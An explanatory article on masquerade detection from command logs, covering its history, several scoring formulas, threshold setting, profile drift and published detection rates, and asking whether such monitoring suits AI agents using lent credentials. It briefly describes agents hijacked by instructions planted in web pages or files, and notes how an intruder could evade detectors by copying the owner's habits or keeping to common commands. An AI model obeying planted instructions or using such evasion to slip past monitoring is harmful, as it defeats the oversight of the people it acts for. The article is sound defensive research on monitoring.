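# Masquerade detection from command sequences, and whether rare attacks defeat it for AI agents with delegated credentials

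## What is masquerade detection, and why consider it for AI agents?

Masquerade detection is a computer security technique for noticing when someone other than the owner is using an account. A program builds a statistical summary, called a profile, of how each user normally issues commands, and raises an alarm when activity on an account no longer fits its owner's profile. Researchers developed the technique between about 1980 and the early 2000s for computers shared by many users.

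AI agents have given people a reason to revisit masquerade detection. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. One common tool is the same kind of command line that those earlier users typed into, and agents often work there under a login that a person has lent them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends anomaly detection for agents, using rules or "behavioural baselines". A behavioural baseline is what masquerade detection calls a profile, so past results from masquerade detection are relevant to whether that advice can work.

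### Accounts, commands and logs

An account is one user's identity on a computer. It consists of a name, a password or other credential that proves the name, and a set of permissions. Most of this research used Unix, a family of operating systems in which a user types commands into a program called a shell, which runs them. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, give the example of `more myfile`, which shows a file one screen at a time. The command is `more`, and `myfile` is its argument, meaning what the command works on. Typing `chmod +777 myfile` has larger consequences because it lets every user of the machine read, change and run the file.

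An audit log is a machine's record of who did what. The Unix accounting facility that Schonlau and colleagues used writes an entry for each command, with the command's name, the account, the terminal, the start and end times, and the processor time and memory it used. One of their sample entries shows the account `karr` running `more` from 13:27:36 to 13:27:39. The entry doesn't show which file `karr` read, because the researchers left out arguments to protect users' privacy. The user may not have typed every logged command, since running a script logs all the commands it runs under the user's name. The researchers used only the command and account fields in their analysis.

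### The masquerader

A masquerader is someone or something acting under an account or credential that belongs to another. A log records which account was used, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. The term goes back at least to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consulting study for a client that wanted to make better use of its audit logs for security.

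A password check tests only whether the person logging in knows the password. An employee who has copied a colleague's password passes the check and is then, in the words of the consultancy James P. Anderson Co., "a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned". After that, only the masquerader's behavior can reveal the intrusion. The consultancy reasoned that a masquerader's work comes on top of the account owner's own, so the log should show something extra: activity at odd hours, unusually frequent use, unusual volumes of data, or an unfamiliar pattern of programs and files.

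The same study distinguished the masquerader from two intruders who are harder to catch. One is the legitimate user who abuses his own access, which the study calls misfeasance. His log may contain nothing unusual, and according to the study, no statistical method would detect small abuses, such as printing Snoopy calendars on the office machine. The other is the clandestine user, who has taken control of the operating system and can stop it from recording him.

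### Signatures and anomalies

Security software looks for intruders in two broad ways. One is signature detection, which searches logs for patterns that people have identified in past attacks. Schonlau and colleagues, who call this pattern recognition, mention attempts to read the password file and frequent changes of directory as typical signatures. All the commercial systems they knew of worked this way. The method is powerful against known attacks, but an attack that nobody has seen before has no signature to search for.

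Anomaly detection raises an alarm when new behaviour departs far enough from the profile of the account's past behaviour. It needs no description of any attack, so it can catch novel ones, but its alarms are less closely tied to wrongdoing. An owner who learns a new tool or changes jobs can raise an alarm, while an intruder who stays within the owner's habits goes undetected.

Masquerade detection came to rely on anomaly detection because a masquerader can do serious harm with ordinary commands. Suppose someone logs in as a payroll clerk, lists a directory, opens a salary file and mails a copy out. Each command is harmless in itself, and the clerk may run all of them in a normal week. Any sign of the masquerade would be in how the commands differ from the account's usual activity, so detecting it requires a record of that activity. Schonlau and colleagues judged anomaly detection "probably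 most appropriate" for masquerades on similar grounds. They also expected most masqueraders to be insiders, since an outsider who breaks in tends to go straight for the superuser account, an administrator account with unlimited permissions. Insiders are hard to catch with a list of known attack signatures because they know the system and have little need of break-in tricks.

### From session statistics to command sequences

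James P. Anderson Co. pointed out that calling something abnormal requires some notion of what is normal for that particular user. The firm's prototype defined normal as the average of similar past sessions. It measured each session's connection time, characters read and written, number of files used, and the like, and reported any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from that average. On a bell-shaped distribution, about one session in a hundred falls outside that range by chance, so the rule was bound to report some legitimate sessions.

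In a smaller exercise in the same study, the firm compared the hours at which five users logged on during two days about twenty days apart, and scored each user on how much the two days differed. The scores were 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107. A security officer would presumably have looked into the last two, but couldn't have told from the scores whether a masquerader had used those accounts or their owners simply kept irregular hours.

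Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, turned the approach into a general model of intrusion detection in 1987, centred on profiles of users' behaviour. SRI built a working system along these lines. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a stand-alone program that observes users on one or more machines and flags suspicious events. Profiles at the time mostly recorded quantities, such as resources consumed, typing rate and how often certain commands appeared, along with where the user logged in from.

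Counts of this kind discard the order of events, which Lane and Brodley (1997), in *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection*, thought was informative. They reasoned that a person's goal leads to a command, and the computer's response prompts the next one. They hypothesized that "a user responds in a similar manner to similar situations", so the same short sequences of commands recur in one person's history. As support they cited the Unix shell alias, a short name that a user gives to a string of commands, which would be of little use to people who didn't repeat themselves.

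The hypothesis is that a person is consistent over time and that people differ from each other, and the method works only if both are true. Either claim can fail on its own. Someone may have no fixed habits, or two people from the same laboratory may have picked up the same ones.

Lane and Brodley built a profile by storing sequences of about ten commands and option switches from the account's history, with file names removed, and compared new sequences against the store. They had no examples of intruders, so they assumed that anything absent from the history came from somebody else. Single sequences were too erratic to judge because the owner sometimes did something unusual, for example, they suggested, when urgent email interrupted other work. They therefore averaged over windows of 80 sequences before deciding. In a trial with four graduate students at Purdue University, the profiles accepted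 between 70% and 99% of their own owners' windows. One student's profile also accepted 55% of another student's windows, so it could not reliably tell the two apart.

### Counting alarms

Later work usually divides the command stream into blocks of 100 commands and scores each block as a unit. The detector raises an alarm when a block's score passes a chosen threshold. The next section explains how detectors compute the score. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 blocks, 20 of which were typed by a masquerader.

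| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masquerader's blocks | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Owner's blocks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all blocks that are bad: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The **detection rate** is the share of bad blocks that raise an alarm: 14 of 20, or 70%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless blocks that raise an alarm: 49 of 980, or 5%.
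- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real: 14 of 63, or about 22%.

The last two are easy to confuse. A false alarm rate of 5% means that 5% of the owner's blocks raise an alarm, not that 5% of alarms are false. In this table, nearly four in five alarms are false because the owner has so many blocks.

The operator sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the masquerader's blocks but also interrupts the owner more often. Lane and Brodley left it adjustable because they expected that sites with more to protect would tolerate more false alarms.

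### Agents with lent credentials

A delegated credential is a login session, key or token that lets an agent act with the authority of a person or an organisation. People often hand one over just by starting the agent on their own computer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that an agent with access to a local user account can impersonate the user and act with broad permissions.

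A programmer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a project's failing tests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent may then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. In a Python project, the shell commands might include `pytest`, then `grep` to search and `cat` to read, then `pytest` again. The model chooses these steps, and the surrounding software, called the harness, provides the tools and carries the steps out. The agent can run any command that the programmer could, according to the documentation.

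This puts the agent in much the same position as a user on a shared machine. It works inside an account, with that account's permissions, and issues separate commands that a computer can log. It also works in the loop that Lane and Brodley described in people, issuing commands to pursue a goal and using each result to help choose the next command.

An agent's account can also be misused in ways that a credential check won't detect, because the credential stays valid. A thief may steal the key and use it directly, or an attacker may hijack the agent by planting instructions in a web page or file it reads, redirecting it to another goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an attacker who works through a trusted procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, while leaving audit logs that look legitimate. The comparison with the shared machine is imperfect here,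 because a hijacked agent had permission to use the account all along. Its hijacking resembles the 1980 study's misfeasance about as much as it resembles a masquerade.

### What the method needs

Masquerade detection requires an account to have a stable profile. James P. Anderson Co. noted that if a user's normal hours are every hour of every day, no login can count as out of hours. People also change, and Lane and Brodley's companion report, *Detecting the Abnormal* (1997), named shifting user behaviour as one of four basic problems for a system like theirs. Habit is mostly what keeps a human user's profile steady, and it is less clear what would keep an agent's steady. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical. An agent's owner may also set quite different tasks from one day to the next. But an agent that runs the same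 narrow job every night might be steadier than any person.

The alarms must also be worth answering, because somebody has to look into each one. In the table above, 49 of the 63 alarms would lead to an owner doing normal work. Lane and Brodley compared a detector that keeps flagging valid users to the boy who cried wolf, and to car alarms, which people often ignore. The invented table also assumes a generous share of masquerader activity, at one block in fifty. When attacks are rarer than that, precision falls further, even if the detector is just as good at telling the owner from the masquerader.

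## How does a detector turn a stream of commands into an alarm?

Most research on masquerade detectors focused on the score, which measures how well a block fits the account's profile. Setting the threshold and keeping the profile up to date also turned out to be awkward.

### From the log to a block

Schonlau and colleagues left arguments out of the command data they collected, and many later studies reused that data. In it, `rm draft.txt` and `rm -r projects` both become `rm`, so no scoring formula can distinguish deleting one file from deleting a whole directory.

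The stream is also an imperfect record of what a person typed. The system can't complete an entry until the command finishes, because the entry includes the end time. If someone opens an editor at nine and closes it at noon, it may appear after everything else they ran that morning. Scripts add commands that the person didn't type. *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities* (DuMouchel, 1999) estimated how common each command was among 50 users, and `popper` and `sendmail` were in the top seven. Both are mail programs that run largely in the background, so a user's profile partly reflects what software runs automatically.

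Schonlau and colleagues recorded 15,000 commands for each user. They used the first 5,000 as training data, from which a detector builds the user's profile. As far as they knew, none of those commands came from a masquerader. They divided the other 10,000 into 100 test blocks of 100 commands each.

Block length trades accuracy against delay. Most users in DuMouchel's data issued between 200 and 2,000 commands in a working day, so a block of 100 could take from about half an hour to half a day to fill. Schonlau and colleagues had found in earlier work that blocks of 500 or 1,000 separated users somewhat better, but they would also give a masquerader longer to work before the detector produced its first score.

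Two of the four scoring methods in the table use only counts, so shuffling the commands within a block would not change their scores.

| Method | What the profile holds | Order or counts | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | How often each user ran each command | Counts | Score is high |
| One-step Markov Bayes factor | How often each command followed each other command | Order | Score is high |
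| Sequence matching | Past runs of ten commands | Order | Score is low |
| Naive Bayes | How often the owner, and everyone else, ran each command | Counts | Score is high |

### Uniqueness

Almost half of the distinct commands in Schonlau and colleagues' training data belonged to a single user each. These commands made up only 3.0% of everything the users ran, but when one of them turns up on the wrong account it is a strong hint. The uniqueness score builds on this:

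```
score = (1/T) × Σ_c  W_c × (1 − U_c/U) × n_c

W_c = 1             if the owner never ran command c in training
W_c = −v_uc / v_c   if the owner did
```

Here T is the number of commands in the block, n_c is how many of them are command c, U is the number of users, and U_c is how many of those users ran c in training. The term v_uc is the share of the owner's training commands that were c, and v_c is the sum of that share over all users.

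The middle factor measures rarity, from 0 for a command that everyone runs to 1 for a command that nobody has run before. W_c determines whether a rare command counts for or against the owner. With 50 users, each use of a command that nobody has run before adds 1 to the sum. A command that 25 other people have run but the owner has not adds 0.5. A command that only the owner runs subtracts 0.98, and `ls`, which presumably everyone runs, changes nothing.

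Schonlau and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2319 for this score. If the rest of a 100-command block is neutral, it takes 24 uses of entirely new commands to trigger an alarm. A masquerader who uses only popular commands can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

### The one-step Markov Bayes factor

DuMouchel's method models an account owner's commands as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. The owner's profile is a table of transition probabilities, each giving the chance that the owner runs command k right after command j.

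Most of that table is empty. DuMouchel's data contained 933 distinct commands, which makes 43.5 million possible entries for 50 users, and only about 22,000 of them occurred in the training data. If the detector treated the rest as impossible, a single new pair would give the owner's whole block a probability of zero. DuMouchel therefore blends the observed pairs with the owner's overall use of each command:

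```
p(k|j) = (N_jk + ν_j × q_k) / (N_j + ν_j)
```

N_jk is the number of times k followed j in the owner's history, and N_j is the number of times any command followed j. q_k is the owner's overall rate of using k, adjusted slightly towards the community's rate. The weight ν_j sets how much the formula blends in q_k. If the owner has never run j, the formula uses q_k alone.

The score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the block on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another:

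```
score = log [ P(block | someone else) / P(block | owner) ]

      = Σ  log [ ((α_k + i) / (α + t)) / p(k|j) ]
```

The sum runs over the commands in the block. At each step, k is the current command, j is the one before it, t is the number of commands already scored in the block, and i is the number of those that were k. The weights α_k reflect how common each command is in the whole community, and α is their total. The numerator is the probability that an unknown person would type k. This estimate starts from community-wide rates and is updated after each command in the block. It ignores the order of commands because a hundred commands are far too few to estimate how often an unknown person follows one command with another.

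In DuMouchel's estimates, the weight for `ls` was 4.317 out of a total of 106.6, so an unknown person's first command would be `ls` about 4% of the time. If the owner follows `cd` with `ls` half the time, that pair contributes log(0.04/0.5), or about −2.5, which is evidence that the owner typed it. If the blended probability for this owner were only 0.0005, the same pair would contribute about +4.4. DuMouchel caps each contribution at 10 in either direction to limit the effect of outliers.

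The order of commands can provide evidence that the commands alone do not, as one masquerade in Schonlau and colleagues' experiment shows. For several blocks, the masquerader's commands were largely `sed`, `ln` and `sh`, repeated many times. The account's owner had used all three, so the uniqueness score fell. But the owner had never run `ln` straight after `sed`, or `sh` straight after `ln`, so the scores that used transitions jumped.

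Looking further back than one command greatly increases the number of parameters to estimate. Ju and Vardi (1999), in *A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection*, calculate that a full one-step table for 500 commands has 249,500 free parameters and a two-step table has nearly 125 million. A training history of 5,000 commands is far too short to estimate that many. Their method instead let each of the last ten commands contribute separately to the prediction and grouped an owner's rarest commands as "other". When more than a fifth of a block fell under "other", which happened about 8% of the time, the method ignored order and compared counts.

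### Sequence matching

Lane and Brodley's method, which stores short sequences from the account's history, needs a rule for how alike two sequences are. Exact matching is too strict, since a single interruption can put an odd command in the middle of a routine. (Exact matching works better on the system calls that programs make, which are more regular.) In Lane and Brodley's *Sequence Matching and Learning in Anomaly Detection for Computer Security*, they compare sequences position by position and give extra credit for consecutive matches:

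```
start with Sim = 0 and c = 1
at each position:
    if the two entries match:  add c to Sim, then add 1 to c
    otherwise:                 set c back to 1

familiarity of a new sequence = its highest Sim against any stored sequence
```

Their example compares `ls foo ; vi` with `ls foo cat bar`. The first two entries match and are adjacent, so the similarity is 1 + 2 = 3. The sequences `ls -l foo ;` and `ls -F foo cat` also share two entries, but a mismatch separates them, so the similarity is 1 + 1 = 2. They score adjacent matches higher because these suggest that the user was carrying out the same routine, while separated matches are more likely to be coincidence.

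For sequences of ten, a perfect match scores 55. If only the sixth entry differs, the score drops to 25, because the five matches before it give 15 and the four after it give 10. For one of the two users whose results Lane and Brodley report in detail, a plain count of matches recognised the owner better than the score with the bonus for consecutive matches, but was worse at rejecting other people.

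In Schonlau and colleagues' version, a training history of 5,000 commands yields 4,991 overlapping sequences of ten. The detector finds the best match among them for each new sequence, averages the latest 100 results, and raises an alarm if the average is too low. This version had less to match on than the original because it lacked option switches.

### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier treats a block of commands as a bag of words, much as a spam filter treats an email. It estimates whether the block is more like the owner's past commands or other people's. It is called naive because it assumes that each command is independent of the others. This is false when someone edits a file and then compiles it, but the assumption reduces the profile to a list of counts.

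Wang and Stolfo (2003), in *One-Class Training for Masquerade Detection*, give the formula for the probability that user u's next command is c:

```
P(c|u) = (N_uc + a) / (N_u + a × K)
```

N_uc is the number of times u ran c in training, N_u is the total number of commands u ran, and K is the number of distinct commands. The small smoothing constant a keeps a command that u never ran from having probability zero. Wang and Stolfo set a to 0.01, following earlier work on the same data.

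To score a block, the detector computes this probability for the owner and for everyone else, takes the logarithm of the ratio for each command, and adds up the logarithms. The example below uses four distinct commands, with training counts given per 100 commands. Its block has only ten commands to keep the arithmetic short.

| Command | Owner's count | Everyone else's count | Uses in the block | Contribution to the score |
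|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | 50 | 40 | 4 | −0.9 |
| `vi` | 30 | 20 | 2 | −0.8 |
| `gcc` | 20 | 10 | 1 | −0.7 |
| `wget` | 0 | 30 | 3 | +24.0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 10 | +21.6 |

For `ls`, the contribution is 4 × log(40.01/50.01), or −0.9. The denominators cancel because they are the same for both sides. For `wget`, which downloads files, it is 3 × log(30.01/0.01), or +24.0. A positive total favours "someone else", and a total of 21.6 means the block is about 2.5 billion times as likely to come from someone else as from the owner.

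Seven of the ten commands favour the owner, together by about 11 to 1. The three uses of one unseen command outweigh them, by an amount that depends heavily on a, which doesn't measure anything about the owner. Raising a from 0.01 to 1 would lower the score to 8.0. Keeping a at 0.01 but replacing one of the owner's `ls` commands in training with `wget` would lower it to 7.9.

Now suppose that nobody has broken in. The owner has started a project that needs data from the web, and so lists some files, edits two, compiles a program and downloads three data sets. The counts are `ls` 4, `vi` 2, `gcc` 1 and `wget` 3, and the score is again 21.6 because the formula uses only the counts. The figure of 2.5 billion to one holds only if the owner keeps issuing commands at the old rates, and a new task changes those rates.

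A different formula would reduce the effect. Wang and Stolfo also tested a version that records only whether a command appears in a block, so three downloads count no more than one. In *Masquerade Detection Using a Taxonomy-Based Multinomial Modeling Approach in UNIX Systems*, Ben Salem and Stolfo group commands into categories, so a previously unseen command can still count as a familiar kind of activity. This would help an owner who switches download programs, but it would help less if the owner had never downloaded anything.

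In the example, "everyone else" means the owner's colleagues. Wang and Stolfo object that colleagues were probably not doing anything malicious, so their commands are a biased guide to what a masquerader would run. Their alternative uses only the owner's data and assumes a masquerader is equally likely to run any command. For the four commands here, that means 25% each, and the score is 20.6, hardly different from before. This method also lets a site protect one account without collecting everyone's commands.

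Using colleagues' data could also make a masquerader who brings unfamiliar tools score as less suspicious than one who uses common ones. Suppose the masquerader runs a command that neither the owner nor any colleague has run. Both counts are zero, so only the denominators matter. The owner's history has 5,000 commands, and the pooled history of 49 colleagues has 245,000. The larger denominator makes the new command less probable for the colleagues than for the owner, so each use counts as evidence for the owner, by about 3.9 on the log scale. The example doesn't show this effect because it puts both histories on the same scale.

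### Setting the threshold

Researchers have no recorded break-ins to calibrate on, so they set thresholds from the owners' data. They usually do this by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the training data, build the profile from the rest, and score the held-back part as if it were new. The owner presumably typed all of it, so any alarm on it is a false alarm. They then pick a threshold that only a chosen fraction of these scores exceed.

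To set the alarm threshold for the uniqueness method, Schonlau and colleagues split each user's 5,000 commands into 4,000 for the profile and 1,000 for scoring. They did this five times, with a different 1,000 each time, then pooled the scores of all 50 users and used the 99th percentile, 0.2319, as the threshold for everybody. Ju and Vardi also used a single threshold, set three standard deviations above the average training score.

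A common threshold can raise more false alarms for erratic users, whose ordinary blocks score high. Setting a threshold for each user spreads false alarms more evenly, but it also lets a masquerader on an erratic user's account score higher without raising an alarm. When Schonlau and colleagues tried individual thresholds for the uniqueness score, the trade-off between false and missed alarms tended to get worse. They suggest that this score may already be comparable across users, since a negative value indicates few or no new commands for any user.

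Other scores aren't comparable in that way. One of Schonlau and colleagues' methods measures how many extra bytes a file-compression program needs for a new block after it has already processed the owner's history. Someone with repetitive habits will need fewer bytes than someone with varied ones, so each user gets a separate threshold. Fifty training blocks are too few to find one person's 99th percentile, however. The researchers took each user's average score and added a margin that they had estimated from everyone together. DuMouchel trusted the individual averages even less and moved each user's threshold only half of the way from the common value:

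```
threshold for u = (u's average score − average score of all users) / 2
```

These thresholds average zero, the point at which a block is equally probable under both hypotheses.

Lane and Brodley set two limits, chosen in their tests so that half a percent of the held-back scores fell below the lower one and half a percent above the upper one. Their detector would therefore flag suspiciously familiar commands as well as unfamiliar ones.

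None of this reliably controlled the false alarm rate. Schonlau and colleagues aimed for a rate of 1% with four of their methods, and all four exceeded it on the test data. One likely reason is that cross-validation tests a profile on commands from the same period as those used to build it. A held-back block of 1,000 commands may come from the middle of a project whose beginning and end are both in the profile. The test blocks came later, when people had moved on to other work.

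### Updating the profile

Lane and Brodley's *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification* calls this kind of change concept drift. Ju and Vardi found that false alarms tended to come in long runs, and they suggest this is because a user who changes habits typically keeps the new ones for several blocks. A detector whose profile is never updated would keep raising false alarms for as long as the new habits last.

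The obvious remedy is to add recent commands to the profile, but this risks adding a masquerader's commands too, because the detector can't tell who typed them. In the naive Bayes example, suppose a security officer reviews the alarm, attributes the downloads to the owner's new project, and adds the block to the owner's history. The next identical block scores 5.0 instead of 21.6. This spares the owner a series of false alarms if the officer was right, but if a masquerader typed the block, the detector will now score more of the same activity as fairly normal.

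Researchers tried to limit this contamination by making the test for adding a block to the profile stricter than the test for letting it pass without an alarm. Under the uniqueness method, a block that scores below 0.2319 raises no alarm, but it enters the profile only if it scores below −0.05. Schonlau and colleagues admit that −0.05 is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because a masquerader who used mostly common commands and a few of his own could score slightly below zero.

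Under DuMouchel's rule, when several blocks in a row raise no alarm, the detector learns from all but the first and last, in case a masquerader had just left or was just arriving. Old counts also lose weight with a half-life of 5,000 commands, so each new block of 100 commands reduces their weight by about 1.4%.

A detector that never updates its profile with high-scoring blocks also runs into problems. The profile fills up with the owner's most typical work, so the average training score falls, and a threshold that depends on that average falls too. Schonlau and colleagues found that normal variation eventually starts to look like a masquerade. The problem was worst for the compression method. Both it and sequence matching did better with their original profiles, but updating helped the uniqueness method and Ju and Vardi's method.

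Ju and Vardi updated each profile once, halfway through the test, using only blocks that looked more like the account's owner than like any other user. False alarms fell from 221 to 163, but missed masquerader blocks rose from 103 to 115. It is hard to say how many of the twelve extra misses came from contaminated profiles, because the update also moved the alarm threshold.

In *Using Self-Consistent Naive-Bayes to Detect Masquerades*, Yung (2004) estimates the probability that each new session is a masquerade. The session then counts towards the owner's and the other users' profiles in proportion to that probability, instead of counting fully or not at all. The revised profiles change the probabilities, so the calculation repeats until the two are consistent. This means later sessions can correct a judgement about earlier ones.

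Gunasekaran (2005), in *Probabilistic Vs Clustering Analysis of Modified Unix Command Lines for Masquerade Detection*, points out that Yung's method classifies no sessions until the last one arrives, by which time the masquerader may already have done the damage. Gunasekaran's compromise runs two classifiers in parallel. The quick one classifies each session as it arrives, while the slower one waits for more sessions. When confidence in the quick classifier drops below a set level, the slower one takes over classification and its profile replaces the quick one's.

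## How well did it work on human users?

The standard test of masquerade detectors contains only simulated masquerades, made by inserting one person's commands into another person's log. Schonlau and colleagues simulated them because they found records of real intrusions very hard to obtain. Some intrusions go unnoticed, and system operators are reluctant to publish evidence of the others.

### The 2001 experiment

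The researchers collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users, which took a few days for some people and months for others. They chose 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders. They left each target's training commands untouched and placed masqueraders at random in the 100 test blocks. After a clean block, there was a 1% chance that a masquerader would appear in the next one. The same masquerader then had an 80% chance of staying for another block after each contaminated block.

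With these probabilities, a masquerade lasts five blocks on average, and the long-run share of bad blocks is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or 4.8%. The actual draw produced 40 masquerades, which made up 4.74% of the data. Half of them lasted four blocks or fewer, and three lasted 20 to 22. No target had more than three masquerades, and 21 targets had none.

The people running the detectors didn't know how many masquerades there were or where they occurred. They knew the two probabilities, but the rules forbade using them. They ran the experiment only once, so that nobody could suspect them of reporting the best of several runs. Every block was either entirely the owner's or entirely the masquerader's, a simplification that helped the detectors slightly.

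The team tested the five methods described in the previous section and a sixth, IPAM. IPAM predicts each command from the one before it and scores a block by how often the actual command was among its top four predictions.

| Method | False alarm rate | Masquerader blocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| IPAM | 2.7% | 58.9% |
| Ju and Vardi's Markov method | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Sequence matching | 3.7% | 63.2% |
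| Compression | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| One-step Markov Bayes factor | 6.7% | 30.7% |

The test data had roughly 4,760 clean blocks, so uniqueness raised about 67 false alarms and the Bayes factor about 320. Each would have raised about 48 at the 1% rate the researchers aimed for.

Each method in the table had a different threshold, so the table doesn't show which method is best. A fairer comparison uses an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The best methods missed about 70% of the masqueraders' blocks at a 1% false alarm rate and about 30% at 5%. Uniqueness, the easiest method to compute, did best between those two rates. IPAM and sequence matching did best below 0.5%, and compression did worse than the others at almost every rate.

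A security officer may care more about catching each intruder at least once than about flagging every block of the intruder's commands. Set to a 1% false alarm rate, the methods caught between 15% and 30% of the intrusions after one block. After about ten blocks they had caught 40% to 50%, except for compression, which did worse. Ten blocks are 1,000 commands, or between half a day and a week of work at the rates in DuMouchel's data, and many of the simulated masquerades had ended long before that.

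Combining methods might not have caught many more masqueraders, because the four methods the team had developed often either all detected a given masquerader or all missed them. Schonlau and colleagues suggest that some masqueraders are easy to detect and others very difficult. The methods differed more in which owners they wrongly flagged, so requiring two of them to agree might have removed some false alarms. The researchers concluded that none of the methods could sensibly be a site's only means of detecting intrusions.

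### Later detectors on the same data

The team published its data, and other researchers spent years trying to improve on its results. In *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis*, Maxion and Townsend (2004) report that naive Bayes improved detection by 56%, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. This is a relative improvement, from the 39.4% of masquerader blocks that Uniqueness had detected at a similar false alarm rate to 61.5%, a gain of 22 percentage points. They also describe their results with sequences of only 10 commands as encouraging. Using such short sequences would let a detector respond much sooner.

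Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, in *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, collected results from several other methods:

| Method | False alarm rate | Masquerader blocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, with updating | 1.3% | 38.5% |
| Naive Bayes, without updating | 4.6% | 33.8% |
| Yung's self-consistent naive Bayes | 1.3% | 25.0% |
| Eigen co-occurrence matrix | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| Semi-global alignment | 7.7% | 24.2% |

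The eigen co-occurrence matrix captures which commands tend to occur near each other, even when they aren't adjacent. Semi-global alignment, a technique adapted from bioinformatics, lines up a new block with the owner's past commands.

Yung's method has the best combination of the two rates, but it had the advantage of using later sessions to judge earlier ones. All of these post-2001 results also have an advantage over the 2001 ones, because the researchers had to know where the masquerades were to calculate the rates and could adjust a method after seeing its mistakes. Even so, every method in the table missed about a quarter or more of the masqueraders' blocks.

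### Why some users are hard to tell apart

Forty masquerades are too few to show which pairs of people a detector confuses. Maxion and Townsend therefore rearranged the same data for their "1v49" experiment, which tested each user's profile against the other 49 users, giving 2,450 pairings of an owner with an intruder. Some users were much more successful masqueraders than others, and some were much easier to impersonate.

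One reason is how naive Bayes treats commands missing from its training data. According to Ben Salem and colleagues, Killourhy and Maxion investigated this as a shortcoming of the classifier. As the previous section showed, a command nobody has used before can count as evidence for the owner. Someone with many private scripts could therefore go undetected on many accounts, even though a human reader would find those scripts suspicious.

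Maxion and Townsend also concluded that data of this type has a serious flaw that hinders detection. According to the survey, Maxion objected that the users' histories cover very different lengths of time and numbers of login sessions, and that nobody outside the original team knows what jobs the users did. If one user was a secretary and another a programmer, a detector could separate them by their work without learning anything personal about either. Two programmers on the same project would be a harder test. The length of time matters too, because a history of a few days may cover a single task, while one of several months probably covers many.

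Another possible limitation was that the data lacked command arguments. In *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines*, Maxion (2003) tested whether fuller command lines would help. He used Saul Greenberg's older collection of command lines from 168 users, which includes the options and arguments they typed. He ran naive Bayes on the full lines, then on the same lines cut down to command names.

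The full command lines raised the detection rate by more than 15% in relative terms, but they also raised the false alarm rate by about 21%. Khalilian (2021) reports a detection rate of 82.1% for full lines, which implies about 71% for bare commands. The ROC curve for full lines lay above the one for bare commands, so the increases were not only the effect of a lower threshold. The arguments helped to distinguish the users, although there was still a trade-off between missed masqueraders and false alarms.

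### Colleagues as stand-ins for intruders

In all these experiments, the "masquerader" was an ordinary user doing ordinary work, and nobody in the data was stealing files or exploring an unfamiliar account. The detectors' task was therefore closer to identifying the author of a text, which here meant determining whether a particular user or someone else had issued a set of 100 commands.

Schonlau and colleagues call this a worst case because they expected a real masquerader to behave unusually, and it is easier to tell unusual behaviour from normal behaviour than to tell normal users apart. On this view, a detector that catches 40% of other users' blocks should catch more than 40% of a thief's. Using ordinary people also meant the researchers didn't have to guess what attackers do. Guessing might have tuned the test to known attacks.

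Evidence from high-performance computing clusters, large groups of machines that many researchers share, gives some support for this. *NVision-PA*, a paper about a tool for analysing command logs on such clusters, draws on reports from security staff. The attacks they reported varied greatly but were "all very different from legitimate user activity". However, staff can only report the attacks they notice, and they are less likely to notice an intruder who behaves like everyone else.

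The worst-case argument also assumes that the intruder isn't trying to look like the owner. The 20 stand-ins weren't, since they were doing their own work. A masquerader who knows how the detector works can evade it better, for example by keeping to popular commands if it uses the uniqueness score. On many Unix accounts, he can also read the owner's recent commands in a history file, such as `.bash_history`, and copy the owner's habits.

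Ben Salem and colleagues argue that behaviour is hard to steal. Someone who steals a credit card number doesn't learn what the victim usually buys, or where. The comparison works well for a distant thief but less well for a colleague who knows the victim's projects, and Schonlau and colleagues expected most masqueraders to be insiders. A stand-in is probably harder to detect than a careless intruder and easier than a careful one, so detection rates for real attacks could be higher or lower than the 2001 rates.

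### Volunteers with a motive

Researchers at Columbia University tried to make the masqueraders more realistic by giving them a reason to steal. In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo assume that people know where things are on their own computers. An owner looking for a file goes to a particular folder, while a stranger has to search widely.

Eighteen computer science students installed monitoring software on their own Windows computers, which recorded about four days of normal use per student. Other students played the masqueraders. Each had 15 minutes at the computer of a supposed colleague who was away at lunch. The researchers told those in the "malicious" group that they had money troubles and that the colleague had received a promotion they deserved. Their task was to find anything they could use for financial gain. The computer held more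 than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information useful for fraud or identity theft.

For each two-minute window of activity, the detector measured the number of searches made with search tools, the number of times any program opened or copied a file, and the share of the user's actions that involved browsing through folders. A one-class support vector machine then classified each window. This type of model learns a boundary around the owner's data and treats anything outside that boundary as abnormal.

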